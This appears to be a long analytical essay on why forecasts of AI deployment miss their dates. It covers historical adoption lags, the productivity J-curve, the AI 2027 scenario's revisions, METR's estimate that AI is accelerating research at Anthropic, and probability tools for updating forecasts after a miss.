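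To benefit fully from electric power, manufacturers had to build new factories, and it didn't pay to scrap old ones that still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs, one industry at a time, as David explains in a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

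Reorganisation was one of several causes. Power from the large utilities became much cheaper after 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe also helped to push real industrial wages 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which gave owners another reason to save labour. To get the date right, a forecaster in 1900 would have had to predict a world war and an immigration law as well as understand electric motors.

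### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising costs money before it earns any, and the official statistics miss much of what it produces. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this affects measured productivity.

Suppose 100 people at a company make $10 million worth of goods a year. For one year the company takes ten of them off production to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The company has also produced new procedures worth perhaps $1 million, but the statistics don't count them. Two years later the same 100 people make $11.5 million worth of goods, and the statistics count the whole increase as new efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier redesign. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

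In the version published in 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if hidden investments of this kind in computers and software were counted. They inferred the size of those investments from share prices, reasoning that a company worth far more than its measurable assets must own something unmeasured. The estimate will be too high if investors are too optimistic. The theory is also hard to use while the dip lasts, because a technology that will never pay off can produce the same disappointing figures as one that will.

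Something like this may be happening in software companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents, which carry out longer programming tasks largely on their own, led to 30% more lines of code and 23% more changes submitted for review. The researchers found no significant increase in finished work, and could rule out one larger than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back.

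If a firm's reviewers can check 100 changes a week and its programmers submit 123, the firm still releases 100 and the queue grows by 23. To release more, the firm has to change how it reviews code, perhaps by having AI do some of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that many firms will each have to work out such things for themselves, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down where an AI could learn it.

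When reorganisation is the obstacle, new organisations should benefit from the same tool sooner than established ones because they have nothing to replace. New factories benefited from electric motors sooner than established ones for the same reason.

### Waiting for permission

A police force that wants new software may have to wait for the next budget, invite bids, get legal and security approval, and run a pilot. If this takes 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 32-fold in the meantime, so the product the force tested is long out of date by the time officers use it. Faster progress doesn't shorten any of these steps, and it can make them harder to finish, because the force has to either accept the old version or start some of its checks again.

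The cost of liability depends more on the model's quality. If software saves a hospital $20 a scan but misses a serious illness once in 10,000 scans, and each miss costs $500,000 in compensation, the expected cost is $50 a scan and the hospital should refuse it. If a better model misses one case in 100,000, the expected cost falls to $5 and the software is worth buying. But the hospital can do this calculation only if it knows whether it or the software company would have to pay, which a better model can't settle.

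Regulation can also stop a useful product for no good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour strict rules where mistakes are dangerous, say the worry about excessive bureaucracy is credible. But some delays prevent harm, as the sepsis tool shows. Greater accuracy also does little to win public consent when people object to the surveillance itself, as Liberty does with facial recognition.

If the same product is in daily use on one side of a border and absent on the other, the delay is probably due to law, procurement or politics. Live facial recognition in Britain and the European Union is an example.

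### Dates that were too early from the start

People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. Roger Buehler and colleagues (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it could, they estimated 49 days on average.

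One explanation is that people imagine the steps of a plan but not the ways it could go wrong. A plan with many steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step probably will. A deployment might need good software, a budget, a legal opinion, trained staff and working data links. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2028, the chance that all five are ready by then is 33%.

Early dates also attract money. Brooks blames promoters who "manipulate capital markets through their promises", but the forecasts that attract funding can run early even if every founder is honest. Suppose ten equally able founders estimate when a delivery robot will be ready, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of three years. An investor who backs the founder with the earliest date will, on average, pick a date more than four and a half years too early.

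Vague or watered-down definitions can also lead readers to expect more than the forecaster predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which was defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Someone who saw only the title could take this as a forecast that machines would be able to do most jobs.

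Exam results can mislead people about what an AI can do. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also read a client's letter, notice that a document is missing and ask for it. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers in 2023, but passing the exam is poor evidence that an AI has those other skills. Similarly, companies had trained the models of 2025 to reason about mathematics and code. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recalls that many people in the industry hoped this skill would carry over to untidier work, such as booking a flight, and that it mostly didn't. In January 2026 he thought newer models might be closing the gap, though by training on such tasks directly.

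If the forecaster was at fault, people with the same facts and nothing to sell should have given later dates at the time. Michie's 1972 poll is good evidence of this kind against the most optimistic founders of AI. A lone sceptic found afterwards is weak evidence, because there is nearly always one.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

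| Process | How long Brooks thinks it takes | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks: first models in 1943, a breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
| Hype | Can appear within months | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses: none in mid-2025, nearly everywhere a year later |
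| Going from a well-engineered product to mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991, adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements can arrive every six months, and people assume that deployment and economic change will keep up. Brooks thinks they can't, because companies wait to see how a product works for others and don't like changing their habits.

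Brooks's examples support the general point better than they support the numbers. He picked them himself, and the length of each delay depends on the start and end points he chose. Linux was running many companies' web servers well before Microsoft adopted it, so an earlier end point would make that delay much shorter. The choice of start point matters just as much for AI. Counting twenty years from the image-labelling breakthrough of 2012 gives 2032, while counting from the release of ChatGPT gives 2042. A forecaster can use the time scales as a reason to doubt a two-year promise, but not to choose between 2032 and 2042.

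### Is adoption getting faster?

The best evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from data on spending and use at work. Leading AI companies' revenue grew faster in 2025 than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey had expected. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, and that about 41% of workers were using generative AI for their jobs by November. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 31% of large organisations surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey were expanding their use of coding agents, which hardly existed as products two years earlier.

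Other figures suggest that AI is spreading more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing. Only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. In the McKinsey survey, the share of smaller organisations expanding their use of AI agents stayed at 22%, while among large ones it rose from 27% to 40%.

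Counting users can also exaggerate how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and trying a free chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer in the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

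A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that these cycles are getting shorter, so AI might need 10 years where earlier inventions needed 20 to 50. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his examples. His reply is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who claims AI is different, but it doesn't refute that evidence. He goes too far in writing that there is no reason to think AI might be different, because a chatbot needs no new factory or wiring and runs on phones and computers that people already own.

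The four causes of delay help to explain why chatbots did better against forecasts than driverless cars. A worker can check a chatbot's answers, and can start using one without waiting for the employer to reorganise or approve anything. That may be why 41% of workers used generative AI when only about 18% of firms said they used AI at all. Forecasts of this kind of use were roughly right or too late. The causes apply much more strongly when an organisation relies on AI with nobody checking it, and forecasts of that have usually been too early.

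Firms' short-term forecasts of their own AI use have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% were using it at the end of June. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and at most 20% were using it by early May, so that forecast was about right or slightly early. These firms were looking only six months ahead, knew their own budgets and had nothing to gain from predicting an early date.

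### Could AI do the integration itself?

The most serious argument that AI is different is that it could do some of the work that delays its own use. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but a coding agent can connect two old record systems, convert the files and write the training manual. There are early signs of this in the McKinsey survey, where 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Building software in-house also avoids part of the procurement process.

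How much time AI saves on a project depends on how much of the work it doesn't speed up. If a project takes 24 months, of which ten are technical work and 14 are contracts, approvals and training, an AI that did the technical work ten times as fast would cut the total to 15 months. An AI that did it a hundred times as fast would save less than one month more. Similarly, in the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, faster coding only moved the delay to the reviewers. Their data end in March 2026, though, and later models may be good enough to take over more of the reviewing.

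The clearest sign of a real change would be firms' finished output rising about as much as the amount of code they write. Another would be small, old-fashioned organisations starting to catch up with large ones, since they have the most to gain from an AI that does the technical work for them. The British government's crime map will be a useful test in policing. If AI connects the forces' record systems within months but the map still misses its 2030 date because councils won't share their data, the obstacle will have been getting permission.

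None of the four causes fully explains the decline of crime-prediction software, which had more to do with the lack of evidence that it reduced crime. The forecast that the software would become routine may never come true, so it would be a mistake to treat that forecast as delayed. The table shows where the causes apply.

| Cause | Police tools | Driverless cars | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Most alerts in early facial recognition trials were wrong | Probably the main cause: rare situations, such as closed freeway lanes, still defeat the cars | Programs often did worse at hospitals that had supplied no training images |
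| Organisation | Draft One wrote the narrative, but officers still had to fill in the other records | Companies had to build up remote and roadside staff to help the cars | Probably the main cause: reading images is only about a third of the job |
| Permission | A British court ruling, EU restrictions and a ban in Santa Cruz | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | It is unclear who would be liable without a radiologist's signature |
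| Forecasters | Dubai never defined the "robots" that would make up a quarter of its police | Musk, Ford and Lyft all had something to sell | Hinton judged a whole profession by one of its tasks |

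## What happened after forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025?

The AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, when AI fell behind their schedule, and then earlier three times during 2026. Theirs is the best public record of forecasters changing their minds about AI. Most of the numbers behind the changes are public, so readers can check the reasoning even though the events they forecast haven't happened yet.

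### A scenario set in the most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the scenario, AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027. By the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of intellectual work. *AI 2027* calls the time between those two events the takeoff. The story moves forward one period at a time and, unusually for a scenario, includes figures for revenue, computing power and test scores along the way, so readers can grade its accuracy.

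The year 2027 was only the authors' modal date, the single year they thought most likely. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten at the launch, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, with about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

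### Grading the first nine months

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions the scenario had made for 2025. It gave each one a pace of progress, as in the earlier SWE-bench Verified example, and the results varied a lot.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
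| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research, end of 2025 | Well above its level in early 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 |

The valuation started at $300 billion in April 2025. The scenario had it rising over about two months, but the rise took about six, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The overall figure depended on how the group took the average. Across all 15 predictions, the mean pace was 0.75 and the median 0.84, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. When the group combined the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, it got between 0.58 and 0.66, and it settled on about 0.65.

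An invented example shows why the two methods differ. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were progressing at half the predicted pace, the average of all 15 predictions would be 0.73, but the average of the five category averages would be 0.6.

The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it had been fairly sure all along how much computing power companies would buy, but unsure what AI would be able to do with it. This is a sensible reason, but the lower figure gives a lot of weight to any category that scores badly. According to Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the speed-up of AI research was at 17% of the forecast pace. In an average of five categories, raising that score to 100% would raise the average by about 17 percentage points.

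That score may also have been too harsh, as one of the authors argued in a reply published by the AI Futures Project (2026). The group wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial with programmers, in which AI slowed them down, and so started from too high an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Suppose they thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and expected 1.5 by December, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. The speedup would have grown by 0.2, exactly as forecast, but the score would show no progress because the December figure only matched their starting estimate.

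The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It predicted that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, which the group judged broadly accurate. But it overstated the leading company's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the group put the real lead between the top American companies at no more than two months.

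### Stretching the calendar

The AI Futures Project calculated new dates by lengthening the rest of the scenario in proportion to the slower pace. In the scenario, the takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025, and ends 32 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times the forecast pace, the start moves to December 2027, about 32 months after April 2025 (21 ÷ 0.65), and the end moves to May 2029, about 49 months after (32 ÷ 0.65). The group described this range as late 2027 to mid-2029.

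The choice of average makes a large difference to the result.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.84 (median of the 15 predictions) | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 0.75 (mean of the 15 predictions) | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.65 (the group's choice) | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 0.58 (lowest average by category) | April 2028 | November 2029 |

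All of these dates assume the pace stays constant, but the group expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in later years. After adjusting for this in its model, it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress sped up after the grading. The group's July 2026 figure was about 0.75 of the scenario's pace. If that figure, like the first one, was an average since April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 must have been at about 0.9 of the scenario's pace to raise the average that much. The first nine months, at 0.65, covered about six months of the scenario and left 15 to go. At 0.9, those 15 months would take about 17, so the takeoff would begin in May 2027 instead of December, which removes more than half of the delay.

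### Later, then earlier

The group's own forecasts came from a separate model, so they don't match the stretched scenario exactly. The table shows Kokotajlo's medians. Full coding automation is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI.

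| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

Forecast dates moved later over the course of 2025, ending with the December model. Three months after that model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date about a year and a half earlier, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, also found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. The acceleration came mainly from models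 that reason at length before answering.

The August revision changed the method more than the dates, which became only slightly earlier. Until then the model had used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI can finish, but nobody knows how long those tasks must be before a company could do without its programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points, revenue and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. They preferred the speed-up and extrapolated the amount by which it exceeds 1. For instance, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years.

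### What METR found at Anthropic

The November revision followed an unusual investigation by a small METR team, which examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the team studied the company's records on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

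METR's main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR's overall estimate that the pace had doubled also drew on other evidence, and it applies only to tasks with clear goals. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

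The AI Futures Project needed to isolate the part of the speed-up that was due to AI, because that part could lead to further speed-ups. A rate of 1.9 is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. When the group recreated the AI 2027 scenario in its model, progress didn't reach that speed until about April 2027. The group therefore reported a five-month lead over the scenario.

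Speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using a doubling of progress as the example. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where this computing power matters as much as the researchers' own work, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much work. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that doubling progress would take about a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

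Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, in informal polls on the company's chat system. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its first trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

### A chance of less than 4%

In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The speed-up seems to have grown suddenly, which may be part of the explanation. One version of their November analysis assumes that it was only 1.2 times in May. The amount above 1 would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. A model that starts with a small speed-up produces growth that fast only in its most extreme runs.

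In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
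| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of the existing model that reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on information from the same company. The February date is especially doubtful because the new evidence had just contradicted most of the model's runs, and the date comes from the small fraction that happened to be fast enough. If the model is wrong about why progress sped up, its fastest runs may also be wrong about what happens next. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned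 that there might be modelling errors.

### How good is the November evidence?

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

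The public evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the new rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the increase also drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

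Part of the gain could also be a single jump. A reader redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR has evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with faster progress. If AI caused 80% of the remaining acceleration, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

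The 80% is the weakest number in the calculation. It is a guess, the reasons for it are mostly redacted, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests another possible cause, computing power for experiments, which is separate from the power used to train the final models. METR ruled out only faster growth in training power as a cause. The uncertainty in the overall rate matters just as much. If the rate was 1.3, the low end of the range, AI's effect would be only about 1.24. That would not have been surprising, since the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

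AI still seems to be behind the scenario in the length of tasks it can finish. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, at the end of 2026. Ramez Naam's test-based figure for September was 26.7 hours. If that doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 58 hours at the end of December, nearly four months behind the scenario. The gap is much wider for real work. Naam found that the horizons in the original scenario were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

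Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but later decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He mainly objects to the last step, from AI that can do AI research to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. Sceptics have long argued that this step needs data from outside AI companies, which a faster research team can't easily produce. METR's investigation didn't cover that step, so it gives those sceptics little reason to change their minds.

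### Was it a mistake to move the dates back?

Forecasters who pushed their dates back in 2025 read the evidence available at the time fairly. SWE-bench scores had risen much less than forecast, METR's trial had found that AI slowed programmers down, and no company appeared to have done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The acceleration that METR found began only in October, and much of it showed up in models that Anthropic hadn't released.

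In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major change because of METR's findings must have been wrong before, since people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up. But those people had an interest in being believed, and company leaders were the one group that Todd found too optimistic over the previous 18 months, so it was reasonable to discount their warnings. A chance below 4% in August 2026 was much harder to justify, because Epoch AI had found acceleration in public data four months earlier.

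The group's August forecast was therefore wrong more in its confidence than in its direction. Its model gave too low a probability that AI's effect on research would grow quickly, although that effect drives the plot of AI 2027. A forecast with a wider range and the same median would have needed a smaller correction in November.

Nobody can yet tell which of the group's dates was best. Kokotajlo's original median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks was 2028, and the November forecast is close to it. Someone who had ignored every revision would now hold nearly the same view. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, the dates from December 2025 will look better than the ones that replaced them.

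## How should a forecaster change a date after a miss?

Part of the answer is arithmetic and needs no new opinion about AI. At the end of 2026, the invented forecaster expected half of a country's police forces to be using a new piece of software on every shift by 2031. She gave a 24% chance that this would happen by the end of 2028, a 13% chance that it would happen during 2029, and a 14% chance that it would happen after 2040 or never.

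If 2028 ends without it, the 24% chance she gave to it happening by then drops to zero, and the remaining chances, which total 76%, have to add up to 100% again. Dividing each of them by 0.76 raises the chance for 2029 from 13% to 17%, and the chance of "after 2040 or never" from 14% to 18%. The median date moves from 2031 to 2033, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything, and the median wait is still a little over four years, about as long as at the start.

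Let S(t) be the chance that the event has not happened after t years. If t years pass without it, the chance that it takes at least s more years is S(t + s) ÷ S(t). How far the forecast date moves depends on the shape of S.

### Three ways to wait

Suppose a forecaster is sure that an event will happen within ten years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. The expected date is year 5. If five years pass without the event, it must happen in the remaining five, so the expected date moves to year 7.5, but the expected wait falls from five years to 2.5.

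Now suppose the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet, is a constant 10%. S(t) is then 0.9 to the power of t, and the median wait is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.9), or 6.6 years. The median remaining wait is still 6.6 years after five or fifty years without the event. A forecaster with this belief could say "six or seven years away" every January for decades without an arithmetic error, so a date that keeps moving later isn't proof of bad forecasting.

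If S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by year t, is proportional to 1/t, the median further wait equals the time already waited. S halves between year 5 and year 10, so after five years without the event the median further wait is five years, and after twenty it is twenty. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) discusses this pattern, in which whatever has lasted a long time, here the absence of the event, tends to last a long time more.

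| Belief | Chance in the next year, after 1 empty year | The same, after 5 | Median further wait, after 1 empty year | The same, after 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over ten years | 11% | 20% | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Constant 10% hazard rate | 10% | 10% | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| S(t) proportional to 1/t | 50% | 17% | 1 year | 5 years |

A delivery with a firm final deadline is close to the top row. Waiting for a scandal to push a government into passing a law is closer to the middle row, because little builds up beforehand. The bottom row suits a forecaster who can't say even roughly how hard the problem is.

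### Whom to trust after a miss

Forecasters rarely know which of these beliefs is right, but a miss also gives them evidence about that. Suppose a police chief trusts two forecasters equally. Amir gives an 80% chance that a tool will be in routine use within five years, and Beth gives 20%, so the chief's own estimate is 50%. After five years, the tool is not in routine use. Amir had given that outcome a 20% chance and Beth had given it 80%, so the chief's trust should shift from 50% in each to 20% in Amir and 80% in Beth.

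If Amir and Beth repeat their earlier figures for the next five years, the chief's new estimate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%. It has fallen from 50% although neither forecaster has changed their forecast.

How much trust should shift depends on how confident Amir and Beth were. If Amir had said 55% and Beth 45%, the miss would have left him with 45% of the chief's trust. If he had said 99% and Beth 20%, it would have left him with about 1%. The same calculation applies when events come early. AI capabilities have mostly arrived sooner than forecast since 2020, so trust on that subject should shift towards people who gave early dates, such as the enthusiasts who answered the AI Digest survey.

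Doubt about the hazard rate can also lengthen the wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is constant but gives equal weight to 30%, 10% and 2% a year. She then gives the event a 14% chance of happening in the first year, the average of the three rates. After five years without the event, her chance for the next year is 7.7%, and after ten it is 5.0%, because a rate of 30% would almost certainly have produced the event by then. Her median further wait grows from about six years at the start to more than 13 after five years. She has learned that the technology was probably hard all along, not that it has become harder. Ord proves that if every rate from zero to some maximum is equally likely, S(t) ends up proportional to 1/t. The wait keeps lengthening only if rates close to zero are possible. With a floor of 2%, the median wait can never exceed about 34 years.

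The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by treating the present as a random moment in the whole wait, which gives a 95% chance that the remaining wait is between 1/39 and 39 times the wait so far. Gott tried the method on 44 Broadway shows, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 had closed within the ranges he predicted. But for human-level AI, which researchers have pursued since 1956, the range for the remaining wait, calculated at the end of 2026, would be from under two years to 2,730 years. The rule can also be right on average but wrong in nearly every case. If you applied it to people, you would expect a ten-year-old to live for ten more years and a 90-year-old for 90 more. It is useful only when a forecaster knows nothing except how long the wait has been.

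### Four empty drawers

A long search can make success seem both nearer and less likely. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, all equally likely, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. You open four drawers and don't find it.

To work out the chances, imagine that "somewhere else" is two more drawers, both locked. Each of the ten drawers has a 10% chance of holding the letter. If you open four and find them empty, six are left, and four of those are unlocked.

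| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the next drawer holds the letter | Chance that any of the eight does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

If a desk has n drawers and a starting chance L of containing the item, the chance that the item is in the next drawer after i empty ones is L ÷ (n − iL). Falk and colleagues call this short-term hope. The chance that the item is anywhere in the desk, which they call long-term hope, is (n − i) times that.

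Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening within eight years, with each year equally likely. If four years pass without it, the chance that it happens in the next year rises from 10% to about 17%, while the chance that it happens by the deadline falls from 80% to about 67%. An enthusiast who stresses the rise and a sceptic who stresses the fall can therefore agree on the forecast. Similarly, police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner are right to be more careful at each new door, even as they increasingly doubt that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood.

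Hardly anyone gets this right by intuition. None of the 61 students gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got the direction of both changes right. In two-thirds of their answers, the students kept something fixed that should have changed, such as the desk's 80% chance. Drawing the two locked drawers helped a third of another group solve the problem, but none of them could then solve the same problem about a late bus. Forecasters would do better to write out the calculation than to rely on intuition.

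In a search of eight drawers, each empty drawer makes the next one more promising only because the number of drawers is fixed. A police force with a fixed list of approvals to collect knows roughly how many steps remain. Nobody knew how many steps human-level AI would take in 1956, and without a known limit, the chance of success in the next year can fall with every failure.

How a forecaster should change a date also depends on whether they accept that the technology may never arrive. In a story that Falk and colleagues cite, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so every empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next. Someone equally certain that a technology will arrive by a given year will become more hopeful with each miss until that year ends.

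Continued spending on a product is limited evidence that it will arrive. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, analyse a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. In their model, a search worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, though it may never succeed. Investors may therefore have good reason to keep paying for a product that is still unlikely to arrive.

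### Sixty-four failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what someone should have expected in 2021 if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it hadn't succeeded yet.

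A traditional answer is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n failures in a row. After 64 years without success, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson argues that a rule that starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

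Davidson replaced the 50% chance for the first year with a much lower one, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (N + n/v), where a higher v keeps the chance closer to the starting figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly set v to 1.

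| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance over the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/10 | 1/74 | 18% |
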